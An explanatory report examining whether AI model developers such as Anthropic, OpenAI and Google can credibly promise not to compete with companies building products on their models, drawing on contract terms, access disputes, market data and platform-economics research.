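# Can AI model developers credibly promise not to compete with the companies that build on their models?

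## How AI model developers came to compete with their customers

An AI model developer trains large AI models and sells access to them. The main suppliers to businesses are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Many other companies pay for these models and build their own products on them, such as coding assistants, legal research tools and website builders. Those companies are the developers' application customers, and few of them could afford to train a comparable model themselves.

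The developers also sell finished products directly to end users, and since early 2025 a growing number of these have done the same work as their customers' products. Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic launched in February 2025, competes with Cursor, whose makers built it largely on Anthropic's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) reports that the technology news site The Information had counted 13 industry-specific tools from Anthropic by June 2026. European startups have long worried that the developers would take over their businesses. In October 2026 Anthropic said that it may compete with such companies "from time to time" in "select categories", in the words of Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026). It is unclear whether a developer in this position can credibly promise to stay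 out of its customers' markets, or to treat customers fairly once it enters.

### From the end user to the model and back

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to find out why a test fails. The company behind the assistant is the application customer. Its software selects the relevant files and adds them to the programmer's request, along with instructions and a list of actions the model may request, such as opening another file or running the test. It sends all of this through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and lets the model's developer charge for them. The model returns a proposed change or a request for more information. The assistant carries out the request, sends back the result and repeats the exchange until the test passes. The programmer sees the repaired program and may never learn which company's model was used.

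Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's list price for its Claude Fable 5.1 model in September 2026 was $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million tokens returned, according to the investor briefing *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If one round of the exchange sends 30,000 tokens and returns 2,000, the coding company owes 30 cents for the input and 10 cents for the output. A repair that takes ten rounds costs the company $4, less any discount for text the model has already processed. The programmer, however, may pay the company a flat subscription. At a hypothetical $40 a month, ten such repairs would use up the whole fee.

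Lovable, a Stockholm company whose users build websites and apps by chatting with an AI, is in much the same position. It sends their prompts to models from Anthropic and Google. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) point out in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* that such a company's suppliers set, and can change, the cost of every interaction it has with its users. They write that Anthropic's move from flat-rate to usage-based pricing destabilised companies that had built on its models.

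Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the research firm Sacra. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those cloud marketplaces, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), an account of the document that Anthropic filed with US regulators in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The three cloud companies take a fee on these sales. They also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Similarly, Lovable buys access to both Gemini and Claude through Google Cloud, and Google's growth fund led its latest funding round.

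If the programmer uses Claude Code instead, the traffic between tool and model looks much the same, but Anthropic both collects the subscription and runs the model. Anthropic pays only what the computing costs it, while an outside coding company would pay the list price. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 48% of company-wide revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If that average held for coding, which it may not, the job that costs an outside company $4 would cost Anthropic about $2.

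### Why developers moved into applications

One explanation starts from the claim that the leading models are becoming interchangeable. The investor Mary Meeker argued in May 2025 that well-funded rivals quickly copy each innovation, so models come to resemble commodities. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, builds on her argument. Buyers who see little difference between two models choose the cheaper one, and the price falls towards the cost of running it.

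The evidence that models are converging is mixed. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic also made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, which is hard to explain if models are a pure commodity. Still, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper substitutes "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Convergence looks more like a risk developers want to insure against than something that has already happened.

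Capital spending makes the danger worse. Brookings cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would spend $610 billion on capital investment in 2026, about three times as much as in 2024. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI products would have to bring in an extra $650 billion a year for investors to earn a 10% return on the industry's projected investment. Anthropic has committed to buy $637 billion of computing power according to Fried, or roughly $800 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). On either figure, its obligations are severely mismatched with its income. Anthropic owes minimum payments for years ahead, however little of the capacity it uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment. A company with fixed bills and insecure income has good reason to look for new and more dependable sources of revenue.

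Finished products may offer both. Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, wrote in January 2026 that if selling models becomes a thin-margin business, developers "need application-layer revenue to justify the capital expenditure". The market analyst Paul Kedrosky reached the same conclusion, and Brookings endorses it. All three argue from the structure of the industry. Anthropic's reported revenue totals combine metered usage with subscriptions, so they can't show whether Claude Code earns more profit per dollar of revenue than the API does.

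Owning the coding product also gives a model developer a simpler advantage, which does not depend on margins. A coding company can replace one developer's model with another's, and its users may hardly notice, but a developer that owns the product cannot lose the sale that way.

### Market shares and revenue

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, produced the most complete market share figures in November 2025, when it surveyed 495 people who make technology decisions at US enterprises. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI received 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and its survey covers only the US, but even a sizeable error would leave the three companies with most of the market.

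Later figures track customer numbers and revenue rather than the shares of spending that Menlo measured. Data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, Axios reported. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and, by Mowshowitz's account, $16.8 billion in the third. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, so its lead may have narrowed.

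The most useful measure of the conflict between developers and their customers would be the split in revenue between API sales and first-party products, but public figures only approximate it. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* attributed about 80% of Anthropic's revenue to business products and the rest to consumer subscriptions. But business products include Claude Code bought by companies for their programmers, so the 80% combines sales to companies that build applications on Anthropic's models with sales of products that compete with those applications. No comparable breakdown for OpenAI or Google appears to be public.

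Coding tools show more clearly what can happen when a model developer enters its customers' market. The research firm CB Insights, cited by Brookings, estimated that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares and together held over 70% of the market. Claude Code had taken about a year to match the share of one of Anthropic's best customers.

### Three harms and three pledges

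A model developer that competes with the companies building applications on its models can hurt them in different ways, and a promise that protects them from one may give them no protection from another.

A developer that enters a customer's market can harm the customer even if it behaves impeccably, because it has a famous name and pays for computing at cost. When Anthropic announced tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised information services to those professions, fell sharply, though Brookings thinks the sell-off was probably an overreaction. A developer could address customers' fear of entry with a non-entry pledge, a promise to stay out of a named product market, but that is a lot to ask of a developer. Brookings argues against banning developers from applications altogether because they bring unusual skills to areas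 such as coding, and a non-entry pledge, like a ban, would deprive end users of those skills.

The developer may also enter its customers' market and then use its control of the model against them. Economists call this foreclosure, which means shutting out a rival by denying or degrading an input it needs. The crudest form is refusing to sell the model at all. A developer could also keep its newest model for its own products for some months, answer customers' requests more slowly, or cap how many they may send. It could squeeze their margins by pricing the model so high, or its own product so low, that an efficient rival who buys the model cannot make a profit. Some discrimination is already public. PYMNTS, relaying The Information, reports that Anthropic said it would degrade the performance of one of its Mythos models for customers who used it to develop their own AI software or hardware.

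An equal-access pledge, which addresses this second fear, promises customers the same models, speed, limits and prices that the developer's own products get. Price is the difficult part. Anthropic doesn't issue an invoice for Claude Code's model use that an outside company could compare with its own, so someone would have to decide what price to assign to that use.

Selling access to a model also gives the developer information about its customers. A developer that bills by the token knows how much each customer uses and how fast that use is growing, and the requests themselves may reveal what the customer's product does and where it fails. Kaltheuner and Saari warn that European companies risk becoming an "outsourced R&D department" for the model providers, taking the risk of finding out which applications work while the developers get the value. Their warning does not depend on any misuse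 of data, and they offer no evidence of it. A data firewall keeps customers' data and usage patterns from the teams that build first-party products, but even a perfect one would not have stopped people at Anthropic from reading about Lovable's success in the newspapers.

A developer could keep any one of these pledges while breaking the other two. It could stay out of legal software and still slow down a legal software company it disliked. It could also build a rival product from public knowledge alone, keeping its firewall intact and selling every customer the same model at the same price. The pledges on non-entry, equal access and data therefore need separate assessments, each covering the case for the pledge and the record of similar promises elsewhere.

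### Why a sincere promise may not last

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Sincerity is not part of the definition because people who mean a promise can still find, two years later, that keeping it would require giving up a great deal.

If Anthropic had promised at the end of 2024 never to sell a coding tool, it would have seemed to be giving up little. Its revenue that year was $386 million, and Claude Code did not exist. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion, more than six times Anthropic's total revenue in 2024. Some of that money would have reached Anthropic anyway through customers' coding tools, but managers who had made the promise in good faith would now be asking investors to give up a very large business to keep it.

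The customer's position also changes once it builds on a model. Before then, it can choose among several developers, and each has a reason to offer assurances. Afterwards, it has adjusted its product to one model and signed clients who expect that level of quality. Kaltheuner and Saari observe that a company may have to optimise for a particular model to get the best performance, and has to forgo this if it wants to stay free to switch. The customer most needs the promise not to compete after it has committed to a model, when the developer has less need to win its business.

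New owners and new obligations can also change a developer's decision about whether to compete with its customers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty of its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite that duty to justify keeping a promise to application customers, or equally to justify breaking one if a first-party product would serve end users better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly, and its minimum payments for computing will not shrink to match. Anthropic would therefore be most tempted to enter a customer's market in a year when its own business is weak.

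However, the risk of losing customers gives a developer a reason not to compete with them. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it could lose substantial revenue if it ignored a threat to leave from any of them. Smaller customers have far less leverage. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that more than 11,900 organisations and individual professionals each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. A customer near that minimum could leave without noticeably affecting Anthropic's revenue.

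## What the developers have promised, reserved and done

An application customer usually accepts a developer's standard terms before it sends its first request. Those terms count for more than anything an executive says in public, because all three developers make the written contract their entire agreement with the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, supersede "all other understandings" about the service, and an individual customer can change them only through a document that both sides sign. Large customers often negotiate such documents, which are rarely public and may contain promises that the standard terms lack.

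### The standard terms

None of the three developers offers a non-entry pledge in its standard terms, and Google rules one out. Gemini API customers must accept Google's (2021) general terms for its APIs, in which they acknowledge that Google "may develop products or services that may compete with the API ...", meaning the customers' own applications. The clause is older than Gemini.

The developers restrict competition by their customers, and Anthropic's restriction is the broadest. Its customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service" without express approval. The clause gives training competing models and reselling the service as examples, but these do not narrow the ban, because Anthropic's terms specify elsewhere that "including" is not limiting. An archived version of the terms has the same ban without the words on resale, so Anthropic appears to have tightened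 it.

Read literally, the ban applies to many ordinary application customers. The same terms allow them to build products on Claude for their own users. But the services they may not compete with include the API and any other Anthropic offering sold under these terms, so the ban expands whenever Anthropic launches another product for businesses. A company that sold a Claude-based coding assistant in 2024 had no Anthropic coding tool to compete with, but a year later it did, without having changed anything. Anthropic has not generally read the clause this way, and Cursor kept selling a Claude-based assistant long after Claude Code appeared. Still, customers can't rely on that tolerance, because under the terms Anthropic does not waive a right by delaying its use.

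OpenAI and Google restrict customers only from building models. Under its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI forbids customers to use a model's output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, except in-house classifiers and models customised through OpenAI's own tools. A startup could build a direct rival to ChatGPT on OpenAI's models without breaching that clause. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain a similar ban on developing models that compete with the Gemini API or with Google AI Studio, its workspace for building with Gemini.

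Even these narrower bans affect application customers. A coding company that wants to depend less on its supplier may decide to train its own model, and answers from a leading model would be useful training material. All three developers forbid training on their models' answers if the result would compete with them. A customer whose supplier has become its rival therefore loses one of the cheaper ways to reduce its dependence on that supplier.

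The table compares the main clauses. OpenAI has since issued a version of its agreement dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, quotes the new version's exclusion of indirect damages on its page *OpenAI Business Terms*. The page's machine-written summary gives the same 12-month cap. Customers who buy Gemini through Google Cloud have a separate contract.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google, Gemini API |
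|---|---|---|---|
| What customers may not build | Any competing product or service | Competing AI models, using outputs | Competing AI models |
| When the developer may end the agreement | At any time, with 30 days' notice | After an uncured material breach, or on insolvency | At any time, for any reason |
| Notice of price changes | 30 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Notice of new terms | 30 days | 30 days if the change is material | 30 days |
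| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 6 months' fees |

These terms contain nothing like an equal-access pledge. None of the developers promises to give customers a new model on the day its own products get it, or to answer customers' requests as quickly as those from its own products. Google sets limits on customers' use "in our sole discretion".

The developers come closest to offering a data firewall. Anthropic may not train models on customers' prompts or the responses to them. It must also keep this content confidential, using it only to exercise its rights and perform its duties under the agreement, and sharing it only with people who need to know it. An Anthropic product manager who studied a legal company's prompts to design a rival tool would probably breach the confidentiality clause. OpenAI promises not to use customer content to develop or improve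 its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Google makes a comparable promise to paying customers, but it may use content from unpaid services to develop or improve its products, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

These promises protect what customers send and receive, but leave out much of what a developer can learn by measuring it. Google's promise about prompts and responses doesn't apply to token counts, billing history or performance metrics, which it lists as other data. Its general API terms also let it monitor customers' API use to improve its own products. Anthropic and OpenAI define customer content as inputs and outputs, so token counts seem to fall outside their promises too, although a customer could argue that its usage figures are confidential in their own right.

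Customers would also struggle to check whether a developer was keeping its promises about their data. OpenAI will supply an independent auditor's report once a year on request, but the audits cover security controls, so they could show that outsiders cannot access the data without showing that OpenAI's own product teams do not access it.

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the ban on competing products, or if serving the customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs. It accepts no liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI may suspend a customer only if the law requires it, the customer has broken the rules or there is a security emergency. Companies that reach users through apps inside ChatGPT have less protection, because OpenAI's *Plugin terms* allow it to remove any app "at any time for any reason".

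The limits on liability would make most breaches cheap for the developer. Suppose a software company pays $1 million a year for a model and loses $5 million in profits when the developer wrongly ends its access. Anthropic excludes lost profits and the cost of finding a substitute, and caps any other damages at $1 million. If the company had been paying Google the same amount at a steady rate, the cap would be $500,000. Both developers apply these limits only as far as the law permits, so a court might not enforce them in full.

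OpenAI accepts more liability, because its cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a customer can claim lost profits if OpenAI breaches confidentiality. As the terms are written, deliberately misusing a customer's prompts would cost OpenAI far more than it would cost Anthropic. OpenAI also exempts order forms signed by both sides from most later changes to its terms. Anthropic and Google customers on standard terms do not have this protection, and could lose a promise a month after building a product around it.

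### What the developers have said in public

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic filed its registration statement, Tech.eu reported the company's statement about competing "from time to time" in "select categories". The wording may reassure a startup that Anthropic does not plan to enter every market, but it commits Anthropic to very little, because Anthropic still chooses the markets and the timing.

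The filing gives more detail on who could keep or abandon a pledge. Anthropic plans to give a company controlled by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Strategic business partners will mainly hold non-voting shares. Outside investors who wanted Anthropic to enter a customer's market therefore could not outvote the founders. This would protect a pledge from those investors, but the founders or the board could still change their minds and abandon it.

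Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter in April 2024, when he said on the investor Harry Stebbings's podcast that OpenAI would "steamroll" startups whose businesses assumed that its models would not improve. He was describing the effect of better models and did not announce any plan to copy customers' products. But OpenAI has since built a wide range of its own products. Its *Service terms* (2026) cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Financial Services, the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Sites, which lets users create and publish websites and web applications, much as Lovable does.

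Google's plainest statement is still the clause in its API terms. The clause's advantage is that every customer receives it before building anything, although few are likely to read it.

### When Anthropic has cut off access

The best-known dispute began in June 2025, when the coding company Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive at the time, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News outlets had already reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships.

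OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of Windsurf's staff, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the business. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. Windsurf competed with Claude Code both before and after the dispute, so Anthropic's behaviour is better explained by a wish to keep Claude from OpenAI than by a wish to protect its own coding tool. Still, Windsurf had to find other capacity within days because of a takeover that never happened. The current standard terms would not have prevented this, because the 30 days' notice applies to ending an agreement and no clause guarantees a customer any amount of capacity.

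In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rival systems was standard in the industry, and noted that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

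The following January, staff at Elon Musk's company xAI found that Claude models had stopped working for them in Cursor. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told colleagues that Cursor had attributed this to a new Anthropic policy towards major competitors. Wu expected productivity to suffer but thought the loss would push xAI to build its own coding tools. This account comes from xAI's side. If it is right, Anthropic enforced its policy by making Cursor, a customer with no part in the dispute, withhold a feature from some of its own users.

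All three cases involved a company that trained rival models or seemed about to join one that did. None shows Anthropic cutting off an application customer merely because its product competed with an Anthropic product. That is some comfort to a legal or design startup, but three cases are a small sample. A developer could also disadvantage a customer in ways that would never reach the news.

In January 2026, Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on users' flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Anthropic said the tools broke its terms, imitated Claude Code and made faults harder to diagnose. Their users could still reach Claude through the API, but they had to pay by the token, which can cost a heavy user much more than a subscription. The restriction gave Claude Code a price advantage over these tools, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

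### When developers have entered their customers' markets

Anthropic kept Claude available in Cursor when it launched Claude Code. Anthropic and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, also competed for staff. In July 2025 Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, two leaders of the Claude Code team, joined Anysphere, then returned to Anthropic about two weeks later. That October Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, which reduced but did not end its dependence on outside model developers.

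SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, has since bought Cursor, so one of the leading application customers now belongs to a company that trains rival models. Kaplan's reason for withholding Claude from Windsurf would apply to Cursor at least as strongly. A developer that promised Cursor equal access in 2025 would now have to provide it to xAI's owner. Developers would probably insist on an exception for customers that a rival acquires, but that would make access less secure for any customer with an attractive product as soon as rumours of a sale began.

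The legal and financial tools of February 2026 show how little a developer needs to build to enter a market. They were plug-ins for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, and the legal one could review contracts and sort confidentiality agreements. Plug-ins of this kind consist largely of written instructions and connections to other software. Anthropic did not need to assemble the databases of case law that Thomson Reuters and RELX sell, so its plug-ins could not replace those databases. They threatened the software built on top of the databases, which many legal startups also make.

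In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, which turns a conversation into prototypes, slides and other visual work. Figma, a design software company, had used Claude in its own products. Mike Krieger, a senior product executive at Anthropic, left Figma's board shortly before the launch. His seat on the board had not committed either company to avoid competing with the other, though it may once have looked like a sign that they would not compete.

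The same launch let users of Claude Design send their work to Canva, another design company, to edit and finish it there. Canva welcomed the arrangement. A product that threatens one customer can bring business to another, which is one reason a blanket promise to stay out of "design" would be unpopular even among design companies. But Anthropic could later add editing features to Claude Design and compete for the work it now passes to Canva.

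OpenAI and Google have made similar moves. OpenAI launched Codex as a coding agent in May 2025 while selling models to other coding companies. In October 2025 it described a contract-handling tool it had built for its own staff, and shares in DocuSign, which sells contract software, fell sharply even though the tool was not for sale. In November 2025, a few months after hiring Windsurf's leaders, Google released Antigravity, a coding product in the same market as Cursor. Antigravity offered Claude as well as Gemini, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply a direct competitor in that case, perhaps because Google is also one of its largest investors and suppliers of computing power.

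### How the developers have treated other voluntary pledges

No developer has made a non-entry pledge that it could break, so the closest evidence of how one might hold up comes from promises about safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training or release of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that with a weaker commitment to publish regular risk reports and safety plans, which leaves it freer to continue development and release. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

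OpenAI had prepared for the same situation in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it would have to acknowledge the change publicly. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and its executives referred to global competition for leadership in AI.

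The three companies made these changes openly and gave reasons, and changed circumstances can justify revising a pledge. But a promise to application customers would face the same pressure. If Anthropic promised to stay out of legal software and OpenAI did not, OpenAI could take the business Anthropic had given up, and legal startups would still face a developer in their market. Anthropic's managers could then reasonably argue that keeping the promise helped nobody.

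Companies that build applications on a developer's models can at least switch to another developer, unlike the intended beneficiaries of a safety pledge. But the developers could not solve the problem by agreeing among themselves to stay out of certain markets, because competition law generally forbids rivals to divide markets.

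## The view that no pledge is needed

Some developers, investors and economists think application customers don't need a pledge. They expect a developer to treat its customers well because it earns money from them, and they expect customers to leave a developer that treats them badly. They also argue that a non-entry pledge would keep good products from end users.

### The case for relying on self-interest

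At a venture capital event in June 2026, someone asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why companies should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. According to Semafor, Mohiuddin called the question fair and said that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor", which both sell AI coding tools. He said Anthropic was trying to "elevate the floor of what's possible" and did not want to replace whole markets.

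The coding market offers some evidence for his view. Claude Code grew quickly without driving out Cursor or GitHub Copilot, and a pledge in 2024 to stay out of coding would have denied it to the many programmers who now prefer it. Legal software has also kept growing since Anthropic released its legal plug-in in February 2026. In July the president of Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, said its platform was processing 14 times as many tokens as six months earlier. Tokens are an imperfect measure, because software that takes on longer tasks uses more of them for each client, but a company losing its market would be unlikely to report such a rise. Cursor's survival is weaker evidence, because it now belongs to SpaceX and nobody can observe how large it would have become without Claude Code.

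API revenue gives a developer another reason to look after its customers. Suppose a coding company collects $150 million a year in subscriptions and spends $100 million of that on Claude. If computing takes 48% of what the company pays, which was Anthropic's recent average, Anthropic makes $52 million a year from this customer. If Anthropic let its service get so bad that the company moved to another developer's model, and half of the company's users switched to Claude Code at the same price, Anthropic would collect $75 million a year from those users. It would spend $24 million of that on computing and keep $51 million. Anthropic would be slightly worse off, even before counting the cost of winning those users and the alarm among its other customers.

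The answer changes with the customer's subscription revenue. If the same company collected $300 million in subscriptions, Anthropic would make a net gain once about a fifth of the users moved to Claude Code. If it collected $110 million, more than four-fifths would have to move. API revenue therefore protects customers with thin margins much better than customers with very profitable products, which are the products a developer would most like to own.

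### Why a platform owner profits from good applications

Economists make a more general version of this argument, which Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, call internalising complementary efficiencies. Two products are complements if each makes the other more valuable, like a games console and its games. The argument is that a platform's owner (here the console maker) will want the best possible complements, because good ones let it charge more for the platform.

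They illustrate it with a company that has a monopoly on consoles. If many studios compete to make games, the games are worth $100 to each person who buys a console. If a single company controls all the games, they are worth only $70. People consider the games when they decide what to pay for a console, so in the second case the console maker has to cut its price by $30 or sell fewer consoles. It therefore has a financial interest in competition among studios, even if it makes no games itself.

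If the console maker then makes its own games, and they break even while raising the value of the whole selection from $100 to $105, it can charge $5 more for the console, so it profits from entry that also benefits players. If it instead drives out the other studios and earns $20 per player from its new monopoly on games, it loses $30 on the console and is $10 worse off. Driving them out would be profitable only if the monopoly earned more than $30 per player, and then, on the example's assumptions, the gain would exceed the harm. Economists of the Chicago School, whose ideas reshaped American competition law from the 1970s, concluded that courts should seldom worry when a monopolist enters a neighbouring market.

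A model developer has a similar stake in its customers' products. When a legal assistant built on Claude improves, law firms use it more and its maker buys more tokens. The console maker recovers the full $30 because every player has to buy its console, but Anthropic has no such guarantee. The legal assistant's maker may send the extra requests to Gemini. The easier it is for customers to switch, the less a developer gains from helping them, so the two main reasons for doing without a pledge partly weaken each other.

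### When squeezing customers pays

Farrell and Weiser accept the argument as a starting point but list eight exceptions to it. The exception that best fits AI covers applications that could replace the platform or help a rival replace it. Netscape's web browser made Windows more useful in the 1990s, yet Microsoft tried to crush it, because programmers might have started writing software for the browser instead of for Windows. A coding assistant that lets its users choose among several models has some of the same potential, because it makes each model easier to replace and its maker may later train its own, as Cursor did.

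Another exception concerns owners that charge different buyers different prices. Farrell and Weiser suspected that cable companies might block video streaming over their own broadband lines, because streaming would undermine the high prices they charged for premium channels. Anthropic would have had the same motive to ban outside coding tools from running on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, because those tools let heavy users avoid the higher API price. Anthropic gave other reasons for the ban.

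Managers may also misjudge their company's interest. Farrell and Weiser observe that business people often find it counterintuitive to help outsiders compete with an in-house product, even when the company as a whole would gain. If a manager's bonus depended on sales of Claude Code, that manager would not welcome Cursor's success, however much it raised API revenue.

The oldest exception applies when a regulator caps the platform's price. The owner then cannot profit from better applications by charging more for the platform, so it has reason to take its profit from the applications market instead. This reasoning lay behind the US government's case against the telephone company AT&T. Nobody caps API prices today, but a law that capped them to guarantee equal access would give model developers a stronger motive to disadvantage their customers in other ways.

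A platform owner may even squeeze independent companies that it wants to keep. Farrell and Katz (2000), in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, modelled a market in which one company makes an essential component (in AI terms, the model) and others make a second component that users need alongside it (the application). The application companies decide whether to enter and how much to invest in research. They then set their prices, and the platform owner sets its price last.

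Suppose each user would pay $100 for the platform with a basic application. The best application adds $30 of value, the second best adds $10, and neither costs anything to supply. Competition pushes the price of the second-best application to zero, so the maker of the best one can charge $20, the difference in quality. The platform and the best application are together worth $130 to a user, so a user who pays $20 for the application will pay up to $110 for the platform, and the platform owner charges that amount.

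Suppose the owner then builds its own application, which adds $25, and offers it at cost. The independent application is still the best, but its maker can charge only $5 for it, and the owner raises the platform's price to $125. The owner gains $15 per user at the independent company's expense, although nobody uses the owner's application. Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. Users still pay $130 in total, so they lose nothing at first.

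The loss comes later, because independent companies invest less when they expect a squeeze. Farrell and Katz give an example in which two companies each try to develop an improvement. At a moderate research cost, each succeeds a third of the time. If the platform owner merges with one of them, the merged company raises its chance of success to a half, and the remaining independent cuts back until its chance is a quarter. The merger is profitable, but it reduces the total benefit from innovation, after research costs, by about 6%.

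A price squeeze can do more damage. If the owner sets the platform's price before applications set theirs, it can take almost all the value of the best application, which leaves independent companies no reason to innovate. Farrell and Katz regard that as an extreme case and expect milder versions in real markets. AI developers are well placed to try a price squeeze because they can change API prices at short notice, long after a customer has paid for its own research.

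In the model, however, the platform's owner never profits from shutting independent companies out, and it usually profits from helping them, because a better application from anyone lets it charge more for the platform. Farrell and Katz conclude that the owner treats these companies "more as complementors than as competitors". They leave out the possibility that an application company might one day build a rival platform, which is the main reason a developer might want to exclude a company such as Cursor. For most other customers, the analysis suggests that thin margins are a greater danger than losing access.

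The theory most often used to argue that customers need no pledge also suggests that a platform owner, such as a model developer, could benefit from making a credible one. When independent companies can enter freely, they stay away if they expect the owner to squeeze them, and the owner loses out because its platform is worth less. It would earn more if it could commit in advance to not squeezing them. Farrell and Katz assume that it can't, because such a commitment would be too hard to enforce.

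### What happened when platform owners entered

Studies of online retail and phone apps show how independent companies have fared in practice. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, examined how Amazon chose which products to sell against the outside sellers on its site. Of the 163,853 products they recorded in June 2013 that only outside sellers offered, Amazon had begun to sell 4,852, or 3%, ten months later.

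Amazon favoured products that were already selling well. The odds that it would enter were 25% higher for a product with an average rating above four stars than for one with no ratings. It tended to avoid products whose sellers answered many questions from shoppers, which Zhu and Liu treated as a sign that the product took continuing effort to sell. They contrast this with the chip maker Intel, which generally avoided competing with companies that had to invest heavily in products designed for its chips.

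Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it had not. Prices were much the same, but shoppers paid about $1.84 less for shipping on the products Amazon had entered, and demand for those products was higher. Some of the extra demand may also have come from Amazon giving its own offers a better position on the page. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering the product. Sellers who had faced Amazon's entry also cut the number of products they listed by 24% relative to other sellers.

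Independent companies fared better after Google released Google Photos in May 2015. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016) followed a random sample of Android apps for three months before and after the release. They compared photography apps with apps in categories that Google had not entered, and used software to identify updates that added real features from their release notes. In the published version, which covers 6,620 apps, they estimate that Google's entry made a major update 9.6% more likely.

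Publicity for Google Photos seems to have drawn users to photography apps in general, giving independent developers new demand and more feedback to work with. The evidence fitted this explanation better than the alternative, that developers were racing to keep up with Google. This is the strongest evidence that a first-party product can enlarge the market for everyone, but it covers only one launch and a few months, and app updates don't show whether developers were earning more.

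Developers may also react before a platform owner enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, used Apple's behaviour to measure the threat from Google. They identified 31 cases in which Apple began competing with outside apps on the iPhone. Google entered the same market on Android in 84% of these cases, usually after Apple, so Android developers had good reason to worry when Apple began competing with apps like theirs.

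Wen and Zhu studied three markets that Apple had entered but Google had not yet: flashlights, podcasts and tools that lock a phone to a single app. Developers under threat reduced innovation on the exposed apps by 5.1%, compared with unaffected developers in the same category, and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%. They shifted their effort elsewhere, updating their other apps 4% more and introducing between 3% and 10% more new ones. The makers of popular apps instead increased innovation on the exposed apps by 7.8%. Many of the threatened apps had similar functions, so some of the effort that developers withdrew may have been wasteful anyway.

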